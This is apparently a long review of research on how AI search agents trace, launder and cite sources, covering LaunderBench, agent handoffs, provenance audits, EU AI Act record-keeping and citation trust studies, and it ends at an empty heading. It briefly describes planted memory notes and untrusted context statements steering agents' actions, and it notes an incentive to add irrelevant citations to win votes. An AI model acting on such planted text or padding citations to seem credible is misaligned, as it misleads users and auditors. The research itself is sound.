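*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) begins with an agent that looks up when Veramoor, an invented town, was founded. Every page it finds gives the year 1204. The pages cite one another in a chain that ends at an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was widely documented, while Claude Opus traced it to a single anonymous guess.

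Suppose an agent writes that Veramoor was founded in 1204 and links to five such pages. All five citations are correct, because each page gives that year. They are probably faithful too, since a model can't know the founding date of an invented town from training. The date may also be right. But the agent would be wrong to add that many sources agree, because that implies each had its own evidence. A test that compares sentences with cited pages will probably miss this mistake, particularly if the copied pages call the date "widely documented".

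Journalists call this failure of source independence circular reporting. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model judge to find the "evidence root" of each source, meaning where its support for the claim ultimately comes from. Two outlets that conduct their own interviews have different roots, even if they report the same thing.

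In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Within weeks, Futurism reports, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, and other researchers later cited the fake preprints in peer-reviewed papers. An agent that found a blog post, a preprint and a journal article citing the preprint would have three sources that all trace back to the same team.

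### Weak claims and matched controls

LaunderBench has 100 scenarios in which a claim comes from a weak source. Each scenario has a question and five pages about something invented. One question asks for the melting point of "Karneth bronze". Four pages, including an encyclopedia and a materials fact sheet, give 924 °C as a well-established figure. All four cite the fifth, a blog by someone who melts scrap metal in a garage and calls the figure "just a hunch". In other scenarios, the claim comes from a forum guess, an unsourced wiki edit, a low-quality article written to attract search traffic, or a piece of fiction that later pages repeated as fact.

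The pages cite each other in one of three patterns:

- *linear*: each page cites the next, and the last one cites the origin
- *star*: every page cites the origin directly
- *fake corroboration*: two chains look separate but end at the same origin.

Ninety-six of the scenarios have a matched control, which makes the same claim but backs it with at least two independent primary records. For the bronze, these include a laboratory's measurements and a certified registry entry. A third version keeps the weak origin but adds an editor's note to one page, warning that the figure is unverified and comes from one unsupported source.

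Claude Opus drafted the scenarios, and a program set the links between pages. GPT-5.5 then checked that it had no prior knowledge of the claim and that the origin was weak. These checks and some automatic ones rejected about 40% of the first drafts.

The tested model receives the pages in shuffled order, along with each page's web domain and a list of the pages it cites. It has to answer the question and state how well established the answer is. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then gives the answer one of four labels: it presents the claim as established, expresses doubt, traces the claim to a weak origin, or doesn't commit to the value. Jiao and colleagues call presenting a weak claim as established "laundering". Five people labelled a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their majority verdict on whether an answer presented the claim as established matched the judge's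 on all 72 answers that both had labelled.

A model could avoid laundering by never calling anything established, so the researchers also calculate

discrimination = share of controls called established − share of weak claims called established.

GPT-4.1 described all of the controls and 62% of the weak claims as established, so its discrimination score is 1.00 − 0.62 = 0.38. A model that described every claim as established, or none, would score 0. The published scores use only the 96 scenarios with a control, so some differ by a point or two from scores calculated from the table's percentages.

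| Model | Weak claims called established | Controls called established | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 0.98 |
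| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0.92 |

Seven models laundered 29% to 96% of the weak claims, and the other five laundered at most 5%. Sonnet's caution about the controls is partly an artefact of the test setup. It mentioned the placeholder web addresses, which all end in ".example", when rejecting 13 of the 96 controls, and it accepted 94 under a plainer prompt.

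When the pages included the editor's warning, no model laundered more than 4% of the claims, so even the worst models can act on an explicit warning. Without it, they judge a claim by how many pages repeat it. In 79% of the laundered answers from the six worst models, the stated reason was that several sources agreed.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar weakness on controversial yes-or-no questions. Four models changed their answers in 70% to 77% of cases when they read several paraphrases of one opposing document, and in 63% to 68% when they read different opposing documents. However, when models changed their answers, they did so after fewer different documents than paraphrases on average (1.3 to 1.5, against 1.7 to 2.2), so paraphrases aren't simply more persuasive to models than new documents.

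People make the same mistake. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave participants four articles predicting growth in Japan's economy and one predicting the opposite. Participants were almost as confident in growth when all four articles cited the same expert as when each cited a different one (a gap of 2 points out of 100), although they could usually identify which experts the articles had cited. This happened even right after participants had said that independent sources were more believable. The effect may not hold for longer lists, since in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, independent sources carried more weight once people had seen many claims.

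### Changing only the links

The weak scenarios differ from their controls in where the links lead and what the linked pages contain. A model could therefore do well by noticing the words "just a hunch", without following any links.

To separate the two, Jiao's group made 100 pairs of page sets, with every page written in the same neutral style. The two sets in a pair differ in only two links, so that the pages all depend on a single registry entry in one set and on two independent entries in the other. The table shows how many claims out of 100 the models called established, next to their results from the first test.

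| Model | First test, weak claims | One shared origin | Two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the links. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately, also responded strongly (18 against 99).

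Haiku and Sonnet had looked nearly perfect in the first test, but here they called more than half of the shared-origin claims established. Their earlier caution came from the origin's wording. A third version of the test, in which the researchers rewrote each origin page to describe its figure as a personal guess, supports this. No model called more than 4% of claims established, whether the claims had one origin or two. Haiku and Sonnet would probably accept a weak source that sounds confident, such as a fake preprint.

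It is sometimes right to call a shared-origin claim established. An official register, for example, may be enough for a town's founding date. As *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out, one report can be right, and ten independent reports can repeat the same error. A model might trace the links to one registry entry and treat that as enough, and Jiao and colleagues accept that the test can't rule this out. Opus may be too cautious, since it withheld "established" from half of the claims with two origins.

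### Knowing and using

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually identify the origins when asked directly, but their answers hardly depended on this information. GPT-4.1 named the single origin and gave the right count in 91 of the 100 shared-origin cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 84.

The next experiment used the original 100 weak claims and imitated a handoff between agents. A model read the five pages and wrote a short briefing for a "teammate". The same model, in a new conversation without the pages, then wrote the answer from this briefing. In another version, the model also filled in a record during the first step, labelling the evidence as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown. The last three columns show how many of the 100 claims the model called established in its final answers.

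| Model | Weak claims labelled correctly | Briefing only | Briefing and own label | Briefing and label from Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o labelled 97 of the 100 cases correctly, yet 76 of the answers it wrote from its own briefings called the claim established. Attaching its label reduced that number to the 3 cases it had labelled wrongly.

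Jiao's group conclude that a correct judgement "is lost in the handoff, not in the model", but their first test suggests otherwise for GPT-4o. In that test it had all five pages and no handoff, and it still laundered 72 claims, only 4 fewer than when it wrote from a briefing. The two smaller models also did about as badly with the pages as without them. Only GPT-4.1 did much worse without the pages, laundering 78 claims instead of 62. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but these models apparently don't apply the judgement until someone asks for it. Asking also helps them make it, because they can tell what to look for from a form that lists "circular reporting" as an option.

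More information about the links isn't enough for the weakest model. In a smaller test with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini had the pages and laundered 22 claims when it also had a full list of which page cited which, 6 when it had the list of origins, and none when it had the label.

### Carrying the verdict forward

The proposed solution is for one capable model to read the pages once and decide what kind of evidence they contain. It writes a briefing and a record with four fields: the value, the type of source, whether anyone has independently verified the value, and the basis for the verdict. Cheaper models then write the answers from the briefing and record.

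When Opus was the first model, the four OpenAI models in the table called none of the 400 weak claims established (100 per model) and called all 384 controls established (96 per model). Using GPT-5 mini as the first model worked just as well on the weak claims, so the first model doesn't have to be the most expensive one.

These perfect scores show mainly that the writers follow the label, so the whole system is only as reliable as the labels. When GPT-4.1-mini did the first job, it wrongly labelled 41 of the weak claims as having independent sources. The writers then called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers based on those wrong labels, and in none of the 236 based on correct ones.

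Developers need to test the first model on good evidence as well as bad. Mistral-7B labelled all 100 weak claims correctly but only 1 of the 96 controls, because it called nearly everything weak. If Mistral were the first model, the writers would cast doubt on almost every well-supported finding.

The verdict has to reach the writer without another model rewording it, but the record doesn't need a special format. The results stay the same when a program turns the record into a fixed English sentence. When Opus instead explained the evidence in its own prose, the writers still laundered nothing, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls because Opus had sometimes added other caveats.

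Some models may ignore such a label. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the small models Llama 3.2 and phi4 counted news reports as separate evidence even when a note stated that they shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro, after reading such a note, could give several reports less weight than it would give one of them alone. For models like Llama 3.2, it would be safer to remove the duplicates before the model reads the evidence.

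Jiao and colleagues tested records with only one claim, but a research report may contain hundreds. Their labels also had no option for a single good source that other pages repeat, so they have since added a field for the number of independent sources. For a one-off question, the handoff may not be worth the trouble, because GPT-5 mini presented no weak claims as well supported when it answered directly.

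*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest if they share a model family, a document collection or a tool. Anthropic found that its early subagents sometimes ran exactly the same searches when the lead agent's instructions were vague. If three subagents send the lead agent the same date, they may all have taken it from one page.

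### What happens over five handoffs

Real systems may pass a claim on more than once. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims through chains of five small models, each writing a summary for the next. They chose claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. An entailment model compared each summary with the original claim.

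When agents in a chain of five different models passed on only text, 94% of the claims kept their meaning after the first model, but only 31% did after the fifth. By then, 29% had gained extra details and 21% contradicted the original. The researchers then gave each agent a record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and earlier handoffs, and told it to return the same fields. With this record, 96% of the claims kept their meaning to the end. In chains that used one model throughout, the figures were 63% without the record and 97% with it.

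Some of this improvement may come from the form itself. All the agents had to write a "concise verified summary", which invites rewording, but an agent that receives the claim in a separate field and has to return it in one can copy it. The first three models in the mixed chain kept the meaning of every claim when they had the form. Testing a form with only a claim field would show how much the source information adds, but Cao and Dou leave such comparisons for later work.

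Keeping a claim intact is also of little use if its warning is lost. Mistral, the fourth model in the mixed chain, kept the meaning of 96% of the claims but returned the complete record only 65% of the time.

Anthropic recommends avoiding some of these retellings by having subagents save their work to files and send the lead agent a short reference, so that information doesn't degrade as in a "game of telephone". The lead agent can then open the original findings, but it still has to work out whether the sources in them are independent. An agent's doubts can also be lost in retelling, just as its sources can. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) proposes attaching a signal derived from the first agent's internal state to each handoff, so that conveying its uncertainty doesn't depend on how a summary is worded.

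### Invented pages and real ones

Because Jiao's group invented the claims, they knew exactly where each one came from, and the models couldn't answer from memory. But the laundering rates depend heavily on how the pages are written. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 30 new scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 96% to 37% on o3's and 47% on Gemini's, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 70% to 7% and 30%. The five models with rates near zero laundered none of the new claims, while the other commercial models all laundered at least 17%. The division between the two groups of commercial models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. The data are from June and July 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

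LaunderBench is also easier than the web in that the model can see which page cites which. Real pages often copy without a link, and a search may never return the origin. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini laundered 2 claims and Haiku none when the origin was present with its caveat. When only the confident copies were present, GPT-4o-mini laundered 23 and Haiku 5. The researchers also ran an open-source research agent, gpt-researcher, with a simulated search engine. It never retrieved the origin page, even when the search engine could return it. With GPT-4o-mini as its model, it laundered every claim.

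The tests on real pages used two sets of ten known errors, such as the hoax that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. When the models saw only pages that repeated the error, GPT-4o-mini called 5 claims established in the first set and 7 in the second. Opus called none established in the first set and 1 in the second. Adding a page that exposed the error reduced the total to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and none for Opus. These cases are few, the researchers picked them by hand, and a model may have learned in training that a claim is a famous mistake.

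For the second set, the researchers also added the old Wikipedia revision in which each claim first appeared without a source. GPT-4o-mini still labeled 7 of the 10 claims as established, apparently because it treated the revision as one more page that agreed. In 6 of the 10 cases, the Wikipedia article had later cited pages that repeated its own unsourced claim.

When there is no link to follow, an agent has to infer who copied whom. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* lists clues that journalists use, including news agency credits, common ownership, publication within hours of another report, and shared mistakes or quotations. The paper recommends using such evidence from outside the article because the signals it tested did not detect sources that coordinated a story without copying each other.

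## Checking an agent's sources against its records

Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a patient should take empagliflozin, a diabetes drug. The agent opens the patient's chart, searches the medical literature, writes an answer and sends the pharmacy an order for 10 mg a day. If someone later questions the answer or the order, an auditor has to reconstruct how the agent arrived at them, starting from the *execution record*, the saved log of the agent's steps, tool calls and tool outputs.

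| What the auditor needs to know | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Which tools ran, and with what inputs? | Read the record |
| What did each tool return? | Read the record, if it holds the full output |
| Which output supports each claim? | Compare the claim with the outputs |
| Which output led to each action? | Run the agent again with outputs changed or removed |

A complete record shows what the agent saw, but not what influenced it. If the dose of 10 mg appears in both the chart and a trial report, the record shows that the agent read both before it wrote the order, but not which one it took the dose from.

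In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish support from influence for this reason. They represent a run as a graph whose nodes are steps and pieces of information, and whose links record how these are related. They then derive a second graph that keeps only the links about evidence. The two graphs can differ because a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. If information flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded whether it supports the claim, the second graph contains only a "candidate" link.

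An agent's records don't show everything that influenced it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that several of twelve models consistently favoured certain sources in tasks such as choosing news stories, research papers and online shops. This preference could outweigh the content, and it persisted even when the models were prompted to avoid it. The record of such a run would list the pages the agent read, but would not show that it made its choice because of a publisher's name.

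Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Why Behind the Action* that researchers studying execution records have mostly looked for the step where a failed run went wrong. A successful run has no such step, but an auditor may still need to know why the agent acted as it did.

### Recording every step in one format

An agent's record is hard to use if the prompts, tool outputs and results are in separate files. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) puts them into one graph. It extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. The standard has three basic classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Standard links between them show, for example, that an activity "used" one piece of data and "generated" another.

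PROV-AGENT adds classes for AI agents, tool runs and calls to a model. It links each model call to its prompt, its response, and the model's name and settings. Once a programmer adds a marker to each tool's code and a wrapper around the model, the software records these details automatically.

The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of a part, sensors measure the print, a physics model simulates the possible next steps, and another program scores them. An agent then prompts GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so one mistake can spread through a print with thousands of layers.

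Souza and colleagues list five questions that the graph can answer:

- What data lies behind a decision, back to the first sensor reading?
- What options did the agent have at a given layer, and what reasoning did it give?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision affect later steps?
- Where did an error start, and where did it spread?

The graph doesn't contain all the information needed to answer the last two questions. The software answers them by following links, and a "used" link means only that a step received the data as input. Since every decision takes the previous one as input, the software will list all the later layers as affected by a bad decision, even those where the model ignored it. An investigator can still use the list to decide where to look. The "reasoning" in the second question is the model's own written response, which may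 leave out what influenced it, as the experiments with hints showed.

The evaluation is a demonstration on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Souza's group didn't measure how often the graph leads an investigator to the real cause of an error.

### A true claim from the wrong source

A record like this shows what each tool returned, but someone still has to match those outputs to the claims in the answer. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this matching for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

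The main example is the sentence "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." The result comes from the abstract of a clinical trial. A checker that pools all of the agent's sources will find the abstract and pass the claim. But the chart contains no such result, so the sentence is a failure of source ownership. A doctor could take it to be about this patient.

ProvenanceGuard keeps the name of the tool and source attached to every output, and checks an answer in five steps.

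1. *Split the answer.* A program with fixed rules divides the answer into single claims. It should preserve numbers, dates and any words that name a source.
2. *Match each claim to a source.* Another model turns the claim and the passages of each source into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program averages the lists for each source and picks the source whose average is most similar to the claim.
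3. *Test support.* An entailment model compares the claim with the most relevant text from that source. Other checks look for shared words and for missing numbers or dates. A small classifier combines the results into a probability of support, and the claim passes if this is at least 0.65.
4. *Compare with the stated source.* The program checks whether the answer credits the same kind of source as the one it matched. If the answer names no source, the program assumes that facts about the patient come from patient records and general medical facts from the literature.
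5. *Block or repair.* One failed claim blocks the whole answer. The program then tries to rewrite it from the evidence, correct the source or delete the claim, and checks the new version. If something still fails, a cautious reply with no factual claim replaces it.

In another of the paper's examples, an answer cites PubMed, a database of medical literature, for the claim that a made-up patient, Felipe Costa, has asthma. The claim's similarity to the patient's history is 0.637, well above its similarity to any other source, and the entailment model finds that the history supports the claim. Because the answer cited PubMed instead, the program reports the mismatch and changes the sentence to begin "Patient history:".

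This procedure finds the source that best matches a claim, which may not be the one the agent used to write it. An auditor would need the tests of influence described earlier to identify the source the agent used.

### How well the matching works

Alvarez and colleagues ran a medical agent and saved 281 execution records. They trained and tuned the classifier on claims from some of these runs and tested the program on 361 claims from 40 other runs. A small language model labelled the claims, and human experts reviewed the labels on the 361 test claims. A second, harder test has many similar sources for each claim, including other patients' charts. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims in this second test.

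| | Held-out claims | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 361 | 263 |
| Block F1 | 0.802 | 0.846 |
| Right source | 0.858 | 0.503 |
| Right source and right relation | 0.681 | 0.229 |

*Block F1* is the F1 score for decisions to block a claim. The *relation* is whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The source scores for the held-out set cover the 260 claims that had an identifiable source.

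On the held-out claims, the program blocked 138 of the 139 bad claims (recall 0.993), but it also blocked 67 of the 222 good ones, nearly a third (precision 0.673). Its F1 was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for MiniCheck, an existing checker that pools the sources, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Keeping track of sources hasn't clearly made the program better at finding unsupported claims, but it lets the program name a source for each claim.

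The source accuracy of 0.858 comes from an easy test. No claim had more than two candidate sources, so guessing would have been right at least half the time. The harder set averages about ten candidates per claim, so the accuracy of 0.503, though much lower, is still far better than guessing. But an auditor needs both the right source and the right relation, and the program identified both for fewer than one claim in four.

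The higher F1 on the harder set is only weak evidence that ProvenanceGuard works well there. If about 73% of the set's claims should have been blocked, a program that blocked everything would also score 0.846. Alvarez's group don't report that share, but ProvenanceGuard did initially block all 59 answers reconstructed from this set.

Its worst results came on claims where the candidates included the wrong patient's chart or the wrong chart for the topic. It found both the right source and the right relation for only 12.7% of these. The comparison in the fourth step offers little protection because it checks only the *kind* of source. If an answer credits "the patient's chart" and the matching fact is in someone else's chart, the kinds match because both are patient records. A missing name or number may still reveal the mistake, but on the harder set, the program that splits answers preserved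 such details exactly in only 56% of the matched claims that contained any.

### Repairs and planted errors

Across all 281 runs, ProvenanceGuard allowed 108 answers and blocked 173. All 173 passed after repair, but in 144 of them the program had to fall back on the cautious reply. Just over half of the agent's answers therefore lost content that the program couldn't verify.

The perfect repair rate means little by itself, because an answer with no factual claims can hardly fail a test of factual claims. The same program also judged both the original and the repaired answers. An independent reader would have to decide whether the repaired answers were still useful to the doctor and whether the deleted claims had been wrong. Some of the deletions were probably unnecessary, since many good claims were rejected individually and a single rejection was enough to block an answer.

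The program caught the error it was designed for in all 50 cases that tested it directly, and no repaired answer kept the wrong source. But the researchers had inserted these errors themselves, making one plain swap in each answer by crediting a fact from the chart to the literature or vice versa.

Neither these cases nor the ordinary runs can show how often agents make such mistakes on their own. Each ordinary run used only one kind of source, such as a PubMed search and the details of the articles it found, so the agent had little opportunity to confuse a chart with a trial. Measuring how often this happens would require records of agents that regularly combine charts and trials.

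### Which source may decide an action

An agent can also act on the wrong source, and its record may still look normal. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its context contains her address from a trusted directory, an old address from memory, and an outside note that names other recipients. If the agent uses the right address, the record doesn't show whether it would have used the old address or followed the note had the directory been unavailable.

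A source's authority depends on the decision. The old address has no bearing on whether to send an email, but it conflicts with the directory on where to send it. Liao and colleagues therefore examined the choice of tool separately from the values passed to it. They used 450 tasks with three such decisions each, or 1,350 decisions per model.

In their main experiment, they added one statement to the context and changed only its label, from trusted and current to untrusted and external. For example, in a task where the right action was to exchange some items, the added statement was "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items." Across five open models, relabeling the statement changed 5.4% of decisions when it conflicted with the right action and 1.7% when it agreed.

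A model that gives trusted sources more weight should sometimes decide differently when a source loses its trusted status, so the 5.4% isn't a failure rate. Most of the changes were improvements. Marking the conflicting statement as untrusted turned 4.0% of decisions from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

The error rates are more informative. The models got 6.7% of decisions wrong without the added statement, 12.2% with a conflicting statement marked as trusted, and 9.5% with the same statement marked as untrusted. Marking the statement as untrusted therefore roughly halved the increase in errors, but the source still influenced the models' decisions even though it had no authority to decide.

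These runs included an explicit policy on which sources the model could rely on. Without the policy, the error rate for untrusted conflicting statements was 14.9%. The benefit varied greatly between models. With the policy, Mistral-Small's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's didn't improve (27.2% before, 28.1% after).

Liao's group also tested the effect of removing good evidence. In one task, the user authorises two bags, but an old preference in the context gives four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers deleted the authorisation, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it chose two again. This pattern (right, wrong, right again) appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models.

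It shows that an outdated item in the context can be harmless until a better source fails. It's less clear that the model made a mistake, because once the authorisation is gone, four bags is a reasonable guess from what remains. The best response might be to ask the user, which the test didn't allow for.

Neither percentage estimates how often deployed agents act on the wrong source, because the researchers put competing information in every task. The labels were also just words in the prompt. A real agent has to work out a source's authority from the tool that supplied it, which the experiment didn't test.

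People also find authority hard to judge. When three outside annotators labelled a sample of the context items, their consensus matched the researchers' labels only 79% of the time. An organisation that wants to audit its agents' actions would first have to write down which sources have authority over which decisions.

### What current evaluations leave out

ProvenanceGuard checks only claims, while Liao's audit checks only actions. Wang and colleagues found that this division is typical. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in their survey evaluates the complete chain from an agent's sources to its final output, though together they test abilities such as finding supporting evidence, using tools safely and tracing what is in an agent's memory. Few of the systems they reviewed use a detailed record for more than one purpose, such as both checking claims and recovering from errors.

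They also found little reporting of records that are protected against tampering. Such protection matters because the company that runs an agent usually also holds its records, and an outside auditor can't easily tell whether someone has edited them. A tool output that software saved automatically is also better evidence than a model's later summary of it, because summaries lose information about sources, as do notes and handoffs between agents.

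For the survey, Wang's group started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions, so they could have missed a benchmark that tests the whole chain. They also rated the benchmarks without an independent second rater.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some records, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that writes general research reports would not normally fall into either group.

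According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

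Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, which reproduces the provision. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, without changing the wording of the three articles. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

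A record like PROV-AGENT's would probably satisfy much of Article 12. It contains the inputs, outputs, prompts and model settings a provider would need to investigate a harmful result, which is more detail than the article explicitly requires. Nobody can be certain, though, because the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as *Record keeping* notes. Official technical standards are meant to fill this gap, and a provider that follows them can presume that it complies. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

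*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check something. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, when someone reviews the work, and who makes the final decision.

Such a log would help an auditor, but Article 12 probably doesn't already require it. The article requires the names of the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that recording them isn't meant to be a minimum for every system.

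Article 12 doesn't require anyone to record which tool output supports which claim, either. The provider of a high-risk medical agent could keep every log the law requires and never notice that an answer had credited a trial result to the patient's chart. Someone could run a check like ProvenanceGuard's later, but only if the logs still exist and contain the full tool outputs. A hospital that rents its agent from another company may hold only the answers, and if a patient complains after eight months, the company may already have deleted the other records.

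## How citations affect readers' trust

Readers of an agent's answer rarely see a record of what the agent did. They usually have just the text and its links, and the links can change how much they believe the text even if they never open one.

### Relevant links and random ones

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect readers' trust, using 303 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 305.) In March 2024, each participant typed ten questions of their own into a web page and rated their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The software cut longer answers to three sentences before showing them.

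The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared when the participant held the mouse over it. After ChatGPT had answered, software searched Google for the text of the answer and cited the top results, so ChatGPT hadn't used any of the cited pages. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, also chosen at random, the software replaced the addresses with ones from other participants' questions. The paper doesn't describe any check that the remaining "valid" citations supported the answers.

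| Comparison | Difference in trust | Who decided the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| One citation or none | +0.37 | Chance |
| Five citations or none | +0.44 | Chance |
| Five citations or one | +0.07 (not significant) | Chance |
| Random citations or valid ones | −0.27 (adjusted for age, education and other traits) | Chance |
| Participant checked citations or didn't | Lower with checking | The participant |

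Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The total rise of about 0.4 points is small, about a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation, and most of it came with the first citation.

The abstract states that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the adjusted analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, so trust was 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The unadjusted averages suggest a difference of about 0.26 points. The paper doesn't report an overall test of this difference.

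The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be nearly twice the published ones. The effect of having citations would still be a little over twice its standard error, but the penalty for random citations would be less than twice its own. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that citations raise trust, but weak evidence about how much their relevance matters.

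The last row of the table shows lower trust among participants who checked citations, but it doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because they chose whether to check. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. Some may also have lost trust after finding an irrelevant link, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Participants who checked a random citation didn't rate the next few answers any lower, which suggests that a bad link had little lasting effect on trust. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to decide at random who looks at the sources.

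### The same answer without its links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) registered their analysis plan in advance and ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Everyone saw the same nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime, with answers from Google's AI Overviews. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

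The references increased both trust and willingness to share. This is the best available evidence on missing citations, because the two groups read identical text. But the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions (on jobs lost to AI, oversight of the police, and inflation), and it was larger among people without a college degree.

Li and Aral also varied the quality of the references. Each participant in the reference group saw the original references for some questions and, for others, a set that included a broken, irrelevant or invented reference. Participants' trust did not differ between the two.

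The two versions in this comparison differed little. The faulty version replaced only one reference per answer, on seven of the nine questions. On the other two, Google's own references were already hallucinated, so both versions were bad. Participants could notice the fault only by opening the right link. The result shows that one bad link among several goes unnoticed, but people might react differently if all the links were wrong.

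### Votes for answers with more citations

Both experiments asked people how much they trusted answers from early 2024. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead recorded which answers people preferred. On its website, a user asks any question, two anonymous models with web search answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

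To estimate how citations relate to these votes, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner of a contest between two sides:

P(answer A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βx)).

Here *s* is the difference in strength between the two models, *x* is the difference in their citation counts on a normalised scale, and β measures how strongly citations are associated with votes. The estimate of β was 0.209. If the two models are equally strong, an answer one unit ahead in citations should win about 55% of the time, compared with about 58% for the same advantage in length.

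For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so a response with an advantage in either kind has about a 57% chance of being preferred. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, which could mean that users disliked them or that there were too few to measure.

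These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also make more claims or explain things better, and users may have voted for them for those reasons. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were close to the subject, and the answer's claim went only slightly beyond what they stated, so a user who opened one might not have objected. Still, a company that trained its models to win these votes would have almost as much reason to add irrelevant citations as supporting ones.

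### Trust and warranted trust

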